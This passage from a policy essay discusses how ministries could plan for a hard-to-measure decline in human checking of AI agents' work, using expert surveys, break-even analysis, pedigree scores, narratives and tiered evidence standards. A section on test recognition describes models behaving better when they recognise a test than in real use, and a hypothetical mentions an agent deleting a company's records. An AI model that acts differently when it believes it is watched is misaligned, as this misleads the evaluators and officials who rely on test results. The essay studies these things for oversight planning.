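| Projects that accept every agent-written change unreviewed | Falling | The most extreme neglect | How carefully other projects review |
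| Permission requests that users approve | More than 90% | How rarely users refuse | Whether they read the request |
| Sessions without any approvals | About 20% among new users, more among experienced ones | How much freedom users give the agent | Whether they watch and interrupt |
| Finance tools that let AI trade or transfer assets | Rising | What agents could do | Whether a person approves each trade |

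The measurements conflict partly because they describe different people and different stages of the work. Averaging them into one index would hide the disagreement. A planner would learn more by asking which proxy would change first if oversight were declining. Unrecorded review would probably show little change at first, while the time people spend on each approval might fall early as they start approving things without reading them.

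AI companies could also track how much of their own research is led by AI systems. That share would be a good proxy for delegation, and a rapid rise would be a reason to look more closely. The measure would not show whether the researchers still understood the results or could continue the work without the AI.

Every proxy in the table measures activity. The share of serious mistakes that people catch would be a more direct measure of oversight, but nobody can calculate it from ordinary logs because the missed mistakes are unknown. A company could estimate this share by planting harmless errors in agents' work and counting how many its reviewers found. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. If reviewers found 40 of 50 planted errors one year and 25 of 50 the next, the decline would be hard to dismiss as a change in software settings.

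### Asking experts for a number

Officials can also get a figure by asking experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them about 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

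For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. An expert who gave 60 points to "substantial", 30 to "severe" and 10 to "catastrophic" was estimating a 10% chance of catastrophe. The researchers then averaged the answers. The experts divided the points once assuming that current practices continue, and again assuming that governments and organisations take practical, affordable precautions.

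"Loss of human agency and autonomy" was one of the 24 risks, and 127 participants claimed expertise in it. Its definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that diminish human control, so it includes much of what other researchers call loss of oversight. The risk was not among the five most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

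Assuming precautions are taken, the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, but only five more than 10%. Loss of human agency was not one of the five, so its estimate is between 5% and 10%, which a planner might reasonably find alarming. Assuming current practices continue, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance.

The scale of harm was a poor fit for this hazard. MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the study's results online, lists ten kinds of harm that the experts used to judge severity. The list includes physical harm, financial loss, privacy breaches and damage to democratic norms, but not loss of human control. To call such a loss catastrophic, an expert had to express it as something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. Experts could use whichever kind of harm was worst, so the same score can represent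 very different outcomes.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find these thresholds easier to imagine for security threats than for gradual social change. Consistent with this, "overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Some may have been worried about harm that the scale could not measure, although the question about their top three risks also went to people without expertise in overreliance and unsafe use.

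### Why an expert's estimate is not a measurement

Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of belief, not as real-world frequencies. A measurement of human checking would change if people checked less, but an average of expert opinion could stay the same, or it could change because different experts took part. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be unusually worried about it.

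An average can also conceal the disagreement behind it. Suppose 100 experts report an 8% chance of catastrophe on average. They might all have said 8%. Or 90 of them might have said 1% and the other ten 71%, which gives the same average:

(90 × 1% + 10 × 71%) / 100 = 8%

In the first case a planner has a shared estimate, but in the second, ten people may know something important or be badly wrong, and their reasons would be more informative than the average. The Delphi study collected such reasons, which may be its most useful result for an unmeasured trend.

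As with other forecasts of rare events, the outcome will not settle who was right. Repeating the survey with a similar panel would make it an indicator of expert concern. A sharp rise in concern would be worth investigating, but it would not show how many people had stopped checking their agents' work.

Even so, the survey provides a figure for loss of human agency that would satisfy a loose indicator requirement. An official who refused to consider the hazard in August 2025 could admit it into planning a year later without any new observation of a workplace, and the change would be due more to the loose requirement than to better evidence about the hazard.

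### When the measure becomes a target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The usual, simpler version of *Goodhart's law* is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

In a hypothetical example, agents take 1,000 actions a week, and 2% contain a serious mistake. Staff have 50 hours a week for checking. They spend ten minutes on each of 300 actions, which contain six mistakes on average, and catch 80% of them, or 4.8. The government then sets a target of checking 60% of actions. In the same 50 hours, staff now spend five minutes on each of 600 actions, which contain 12 mistakes on average, and catch 30% of them, or 3.6. The official indicator, the share of actions checked, has doubled, but oversight is worse because staff catch fewer mistakes.

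Planted errors would be less vulnerable to this, because staff would have to find them. Staff could still learn what planted errors look like, so the company would need to keep changing them. The problem is smaller for an indicator that governments use only to decide whether to investigate, since companies then gain less by improving the figure.

Goodhart's law may also contribute to the hazard itself. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2019 warning by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe. User approval is easy to measure, and Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher-than-average share of thumbs-up ratings. A company that trained its chatbot only to win approval might therefore encourage the conversations that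 most undermine people's judgement.

The evidence for that last step is mixed. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how often such replies appeared. The preference model had been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the influence of user approval, but it did not reliably discourage disempowering replies.

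### Who holds the data

Anthropic, which makes Claude, employed the conversation study's lead researchers, supplied the conversations and built the models that rated them. The conversations are private, for good reason, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same data. The researchers published their rating instructions, so another company could run the same study on its own chatbot. Until several companies do, nobody can tell whether Claude's rates are typical.

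The company's control over the data also affects what anyone can learn about the past. The company kept ordinary conversations only briefly, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend in rated ones, and much of the uncertainty about the trend's cause comes from that restriction. A small random sample, stored securely with users' consent, would have given them a much better baseline.

No single company has all the information needed to measure oversight at work. An AI developer can see that a user clicked "approve", while the employer may know whether that user had time to read what they were approving.

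### Models that recognise a test

Researchers can measure some parts of the hazard without company logs by testing whether models deceive people or evade monitoring. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly behave better when they recognise a test, which would make the results less reliable.

In the simplest case, a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of real tasks, recognises a fraction *q* of tests, and always behaves well in those. Testers will then observe misbehaviour at a rate of

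*r* × (1 − *q*).

If a model misbehaves 2% of the time in real use but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises 20% of tests, testers will see a rate of 1.6%. If a later model with the same true rate recognises 80% of tests, they will see 0.4%. The measured rate has fallen by three-quarters, although the model behaves no better in real use. An official who relied on the measured rate might relax human checking just when that checking was the main remaining safeguard.

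This problem affects tests of models much more than studies of people. It would not have distorted the Polish doctors' results, and the users in the conversation study were not taking part in a test. Testers can reduce it by making scenarios more realistic or by looking for signs of test recognition inside the model. They can also compare test results with a sample of real use, but that again requires records held by AI companies and their customers.

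## Standards that admit a trend without a number

Better measurements of human oversight may take years, and some norm shifts may never have an agreed measure. A ministry that wants to consider such trends now needs another way to separate serious warnings from weak ones. Economists, philosophers, literary scholars and forecasters have proposed methods that deal with different gaps in the evidence, so a ministry can combine them.

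### Asking how large the effect would have to be

U.S. federal agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of major rules, but an executive order lets them describe in words values that have no price, such as dignity and fairness. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) reports that agencies did not quantify either costs or benefits for 11 of the 30 major rules the White House reviewed in fiscal year 2023, excluding rules that only transfer federal money.

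*Break-even analysis* calculates how large an unquantified benefit would have to be to justify the cost. Analysts add up the costs, subtract the benefits they can express in money, and divide the shortfall by the number of people or events affected. Officials then judge whether the unquantified benefit per person or event is plausibly worth that much. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis, tells agencies to do this when unquantified effects are likely to be important.

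The Biden administration replaced the 2003 circular in November 2023, but the Trump White House later ordered the budget office to reinstate it. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, dates the reversal to January 2025. Break-even analysis remained in the guidance because the 2003 text already recommended it.

Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, describes how the US Justice Department used the method for a rule on wheelchair access to single-user toilets. For rooms whose doors open outwards, the costs exceeded the monetary benefits by $32.6 million a year, and the department expected disabled people to use the rooms 677 million times a year:

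$32.6 million / 677 million uses ≈ $0.05 per use.

The rule was worthwhile if people valued safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at about five cents a visit, which few officials would dispute. Rooms with inward-opening doors were harder to justify because they needed more expensive alterations and would have far fewer users, which raised the break-even value to about $2.20 a visit.

Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, suggests that officials can make the final judgement less arbitrary by looking for a lower or upper bound on the benefit, or by comparing it with a harm that the government has already valued. Otherwise, they should state what would have to be true for the rule to be worthwhile. The Department of Transportation skipped this step in 2014 when it required rear-view cameras in new cars. The costs exceeded the monetary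 benefits by at least $200 million on most assumptions, and the department justified the rule partly by citing the anguish of parents who run over their own children. At the standard value of $9 million per life, that anguish and the other unquantified benefits had to be worth as much as saving about 22 more lives. If the department had published that figure, critics could have disputed it.

The method also works for the running example. Suppose a ministry fears that unchecked AI agents will cause a failure like the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the outage cost America's 500 largest companies about $5.4 billion. To break even, a measure that costs *C* a year must lower the yearly chance of such a failure by *C* / $5.4 billion. The costs in the table are invented.

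| Measure | Yearly cost | Must lower the yearly chance of failure by |
|---|---|---|
| A trial of how many mistakes reviewers catch | $2.7 million | 0.05 percentage points |
| A duty to keep logs of human checks | $54 million | 1 point |
| Compulsory human approval of important actions | $2.7 billion | 50 points |

Compulsory approval makes sense only if such failures would otherwise happen at least every other year or would do much more damage than the 2024 outage. The trial would be justified even if it made very little difference. It prevents nothing by itself, so its value depends on what officials do with the results.

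Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that officials who cannot estimate a risk can reliably say how large or small it might be. For example, agencies failed to anticipate that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown, and people who work closely together tend to dismiss unlikely disasters. Farber also warns against asking only whether the benefit will probably exceed the cost. Suppose a measure costs $50 million and has a 90% chance of preventing $10 million in harm and a 10% chance of preventing $1 billion. The benefit will probably be less than the cost, but the average benefit is $109 million.

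The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) describes a hypothetical project that would kill a thousand sea otters but otherwise bring a net gain of $5 million. People may respond differently if asked whether an otter is worth $5,000 than if asked whether ten million people should each give up fifty cents to save the otters. Norm shifts are even harder to assess because people disagree about whether they are costs or benefits, and the method can't be used to settle that disagreement.

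### Scoring where a claim comes from

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who study how governments use science, proposed a notation called NUSAP in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990) to show officials how well founded a figure is. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three give a quantity and its margin of error. The assessment is an expert's view of the figure's reliability, and the pedigree is a set of scores for how it was produced.

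Dutch environmental scientists adopted the method after a public dispute. In 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a statistician at the national institute for public health and the environment, accused his employer of relying too much on computer models and too little on measurements. The institute then commissioned guidance on uncertainty, and Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues used pedigree scores to find weak points in official estimates, such as those for solvent emissions from paint.

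The scale runs from 0 to 4. The table applies it to two figures about AI oversight: the share of agent-written code changes with no recorded review, and experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from loss of human agency. The scores are only illustrative.

| Criterion | What earns a 4 | Unreviewed changes (61%) | Expert estimate (5–10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | An exact measure of the thing itself | 2 | 1 |
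| Empirical basis | Many direct measurements | 4 | 1 |
| Method | The best available practice | 3 | 2 |
| Validation | Comparison with independent measurements | 1 | 0 |

Either figure could satisfy a loose indicator requirement, but the scores show how much more observation supports the first. A panel can also score claims that contain no figures. A small randomised experiment supports the claim that people who learn with AI become worse at finding errors, so that claim might score 3 for its empirical basis, higher than many official statistics would.

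Scorers often disagree, so a panel should publish the range of its scores. A larger problem is that pedigree scores rate the evidence for a trend but not how dangerous the trend is. A trivial trend can score 4 on every criterion, and Funtowicz and Ravetz set no score at which a government should start planning. Officials may also be tempted to add up the scores, which would let a large sample compensate for a proxy that measures the wrong thing.

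### Listening to stories

Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Claire Craig, a former director of Britain's Government Office for Science, defend narrative evidence in *Storylistening* (2021). They want public bodies to gather and analyse stories as carefully as they do scientific evidence, and to use the two together. Their cases include AI, climate change, the economy and nuclear weapons.

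A story can be useful to planners without being true. According to Dillon and Craig, stories offer other points of view, create and hold together group identities, model how a system works, and help people anticipate the future. A listener asks which of these a story is doing, who tells it, and whose stories are missing. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), for example, people depend on a vast machine that nobody understands as a whole any longer. The story models how skills could disappear while everything still seems to work. It is not evidence that this will happen, but a planner could look for the same sequence in a real company.

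The approach is particularly useful for soft impacts, like those coeliac patients feared the pill would have. Office workers could similarly report when they stopped reading what their AI agents write and whether anyone minded.

One such exercise has already covered AI. In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, published a study of stories about AI, and Dillon's and Craig's institutions both contributed to it. According to the study, common images of humanlike robots and extreme futures can draw attention away from the problems of existing systems. This is a useful warning for any ministry that collects narratives, because the stories people already know are likely to be about a sudden takeover.

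Storylistening has no rule for how much a story should change an estimate of a danger. Two trained readers can draw different lessons from the same stories, and a minister has no obvious way to choose between those lessons. The method is more useful for finding a trend and explaining why it might matter than for deciding whether to spend money on it.

### Clusters of forecastable questions

*A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article by J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, proposes a way to connect scenarios with probabilities. Planners first write contrasting scenarios. For each one, they list events that would be more likely if that scenario were unfolding, and ask forecasters how likely each event is. Together, the forecasts can suggest which scenario is becoming more likely, though any one of them reveals little. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology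 began testing a similar approach that year with a public forecasting site called Foretell.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a panel considers two futures. In one, people lose the ability to check AI agents, and in the other, automatic monitors safely take over the work. The panel thinks there is an 80% chance in the first future, and a 30% chance in the second, that a large insurer will refuse to cover unreviewed agent actions by 2028. Forecasters who have not seen the scenarios put the chance at 45%. If *w* is the probability of the first future, then

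0.45 = 0.80*w* + 0.30(1 − *w*), so *w* = 0.30.

A second question might be whether most large software companies will stop teaching recruits to review code. If the panel's figures are 50% and 10%, and the forecasters say 30%, then *w* is 0.50. The two answers conflict, so either somebody has misjudged a probability or the panel has left out the future the world is heading for. This is useful because the panel can then argue about one insurer or one hiring practice rather than humanity's future as a whole.

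Forecasters can be graded on these questions within a few years. But the panel's own figures are conditional forecasts, which have a weaker track record. Also, when people change their minds about what they ought to check, there may be no observable event to ask forecasters about until late in that change.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A ministry can also require stronger evidence for more expensive responses. Under *tiered admission*, weak evidence is enough for monitoring and study, but preparations require stronger evidence, and regulation stronger still. The standard rises with cost because a more expensive response has to achieve more to break even. In the break-even table, a trial costing $2.7 million has to achieve a thousandth as much as a rule costing $2.7 billion.

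Medicine regulators have accepted evidence of unmeasured trends for decades. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report side effects on suspicion alone. The reports cannot show how common a side effect is, because many cases go unreported, but a group of similar reports can lead the regulator to investigate. It may then add a warning to the leaflet, restrict the drug or, with good enough evidence, withdraw it.

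Governments responded to damage to the ozone layer in similar steps. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how gases used in aerosol cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone, although nobody had yet observed a loss. After further research, the United States banned most aerosols containing the gases in 1978, when manufacturers already had cheap substitutes. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit production of the gases.

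Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who point out that the prediction of ozone damage led people to look for it. The ozone case was fortunate, however, because British scientists had been measuring Antarctic ozone since 1957 and so had a baseline. Planners who suspect a fall in human checking have no baseline.

The first tiers depend on someone collecting reports. When Casper and colleagues compared six countries and the EU in February 2025, only the EU required AI developers to monitor their most advanced systems after release and report on them. Britain met only one of their 15 goals for gathering evidence, which was to have an AI institute. Casper and colleagues think wrongly including a company in such rules does little harm, since the company only has to do some extra paperwork.

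### A test with six parts

The test below combines these proposals with existing rules. American intelligence analysts name evidence that would change their conclusions, EU experts can raise a qualified alert that gives reasons but no figure, OpenAI studies some hazards before it can measure them, and every risk on Britain's national register has an owner. No government or company appears to use all six parts of the test together.

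| Requirement | What the entry must contain | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A causal account from the change to a harm, step by step | Reading a trend into coincidences |
| Independent observations | At least two, from sources that do not rely on each other | Trusting a single source, as with Curveball in Iraq |
| Counter-evidence | Something that could appear early and would weaken the case | An assumption like the one about the Shah, which only his fall could disprove |
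| Owner | A named official with a budget for the next step | A warning that everybody knows about and nobody handles |
| Review date | A date on which the entry lapses unless the owner renews it in public | A list that only grows |
| Search for an indicator | A funded attempt at measurement, published even if it fails | A trend that stays unmeasured because nobody tried |

A trend qualifies for monitoring if it has a mechanism and one credible observation. If it meets all six requirements, the ministry pays for a study. Preparations such as training and backup plans require a finding that the trend is real in at least one important setting. Regulation requires either an indicator or a published break-even calculation with bounds that outside experts find defensible.

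The test would have made some difference in past cases. Lucy Deane's 1898 warning about asbestos would have qualified because it had a mechanism and support from a second observer, the medical inspector. The search for an indicator would probably have led doctors to examine the workers long before 1930. The suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons would also have qualified, but only for study, which in that case meant sending inspectors. Someone who knew neither outcome might have applied the test differently.

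### The running example under three standards

Suppose a researcher asks three ministries to plan for a decline in human checking of AI agents. All three have the same evidence, mostly from programming, but each applies a different standard to it.

The ministry with a strict indicator requirement wants a quantity that someone has measured repeatedly in the same way. The closest available measure is the share of open-source projects that accept every agent-written change without review, which is falling. Officials therefore record that review is improving and return the proposal. They may be right about open-source software, but if checking is declining in banks and hospitals, they won't find out until someone else pays to measure it.

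The tiered ministry applies the six-part test. The mechanism is plausible, since agents can produce more work than staff have time to read. Anthropic's approval figures and its change of default concern the same product, so officials count them as one source and the study of unreviewed code changes as another. Evidence against the trend includes the extra rounds of review that people give AI-generated code. The trend qualifies for study, so the ministry appoints an owner and runs a planted-error trial in its own offices.

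With about 140 planted errors a year, the ministry would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 65%, if each error is an independent test. Officials announce beforehand that they will consult on a duty to keep logs if the rate falls that far, and go back to watching the trend if it holds steady. They also tell government departments to start keeping their own logs now, which is cheap and easy to stop. The trial could miss a smaller decline, and civil servants may not check agents' work the way other people do.

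The ministry that accepts narrative alone finds the researcher's account convincing and has no rule for how far to act on it. If a minister has just read about an agent that deleted a company's records, the ministry may require a person to approve every important action. Users who already approve 97% of requests would probably approve these as well, and companies would be paying for approvals that involve little checking. But this ministry is the only one of the three to impose any requirement on companies in the first year. If checking is declining fast, a better-designed rule in that year could have preserved skills that the other two will struggle to restore.

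### An AI worry that faded

Early in 2024, many people feared that AI-generated fakes would disrupt that year's elections. About half of the world's population lived in countries due to vote. In a World Economic Forum survey, roughly 1,500 experts had ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to stay at home.

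The expected disruption of elections did not occur. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 27 AI-generated items that spread widely during the British, French and European Parliament elections, but no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the false information that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around major elections, though the company had an interest in reporting a low figure. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone.

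| Standard | What a ministry would have done in early 2024 | Where that would have left it a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Strict indicator | Declined to plan, because nobody had measured how fakes affect votes | Right about the elections, but unprepared for calls with cloned voices |
| Tiered | Counted fakes, given election officials a contact at each platform, and set a review for after the last vote | Back to watching, after spending some staff time |
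| Narrative alone | Passed a law against deceptive AI content | Defending the law with little harm to point to |

California had a case similar to the one in the last row. In September 2024, Governor Newsom signed a law that let people sue over deceptive AI content about elections. Within weeks, a federal judge blocked most of it as a probable violation of free speech.

The tiered ministry would also have raised a false alarm, though it would have wasted less on it. With incidents in two countries and a simple mechanism, an anxious panel could easily have moved from study to preparations.

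The prediction about 2024 failed, but calling the broader worry a false alarm also takes some judgement. Precautions may have prevented some of the harm, since American regulators ruled cloned voices in automated calls illegal in February 2024 and platforms were alert. Experts surveyed in late 2025 still placed false information among the five most severe AI risks.

### Objections

If planners can admit a trend without a number, their list could grow without limit. Its eventual length is the number of trends admitted each year times the average number of years each one stays. A ministry that admits 12 trends a year and keeps each for two years will have a list of 24, but if it never removes any, it will have 120 after a decade. Legal Planet adds that every extra analysis takes staff time that could have gone into other rules. The best remedy is to remove trends by default on their review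 date and to cap the number of studies. A cap forces officials to rank unmeasured trends, though, and they have no common scale. Pedigree scores and break-even values would help, but much of the ranking would still depend on judgement.

People who tell good stories, or can pay someone to tell them, may also capture the process. Requiring independent observations makes this harder, as does publishing who proposed each entry and who funded the evidence. Powerful groups can manipulate numbers too, as the American command in Saigon did when it kept the irregulars out of its count. The opposite problem, that nobody speaks up about some hazards, has no good solution. For instance, employees who are glad to stop checking will not complain to a ministry. Officials can go out and ask, as Dillon and Craig recommend, but they must first suspect a problem.

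A sceptic on the other side might say that ministries put problems under "study" when they want to forget them. A public if-then commitment makes inaction more embarrassing, and an owner who has to renew an entry in public must at least give a reason, but neither guarantees action. A minister can ignore an announced trigger, and British governments took decades to ban asbestos after they had figures. A trend that nobody can measure could also remain under study indefinitely, unless officials can put defensible bounds on the harm. For such a trend, the top tier comes close to requiring an indicator.

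Businesses are more likely to fear regulation based on speculation. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty*, find it puzzling that agencies issue rules without valuing all the benefits, and The Regulatory Review quotes their warning that such rules may not be worth what they cost. Tiered admission answers much of this concern, because a causal story alone never justifies the expensive measures, and opponents can challenge a specific, published break-even figure.

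When a change could become irreversible before a study is finished, officials have to choose between acting on a guess and accepting a loss they may never be able to undo. Sunstein, borrowing a term from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, says that governments must occasionally "opt" when a decision involves their basic values and they have no helpful numbers. Whether to let AI systems take over a kind of decision that people have always made may be such a choice. Officials who keep a risk register have no special authority to make it. The British precedent on embryo research, a public inquiry followed by a vote in Parliament, is probably a better model.
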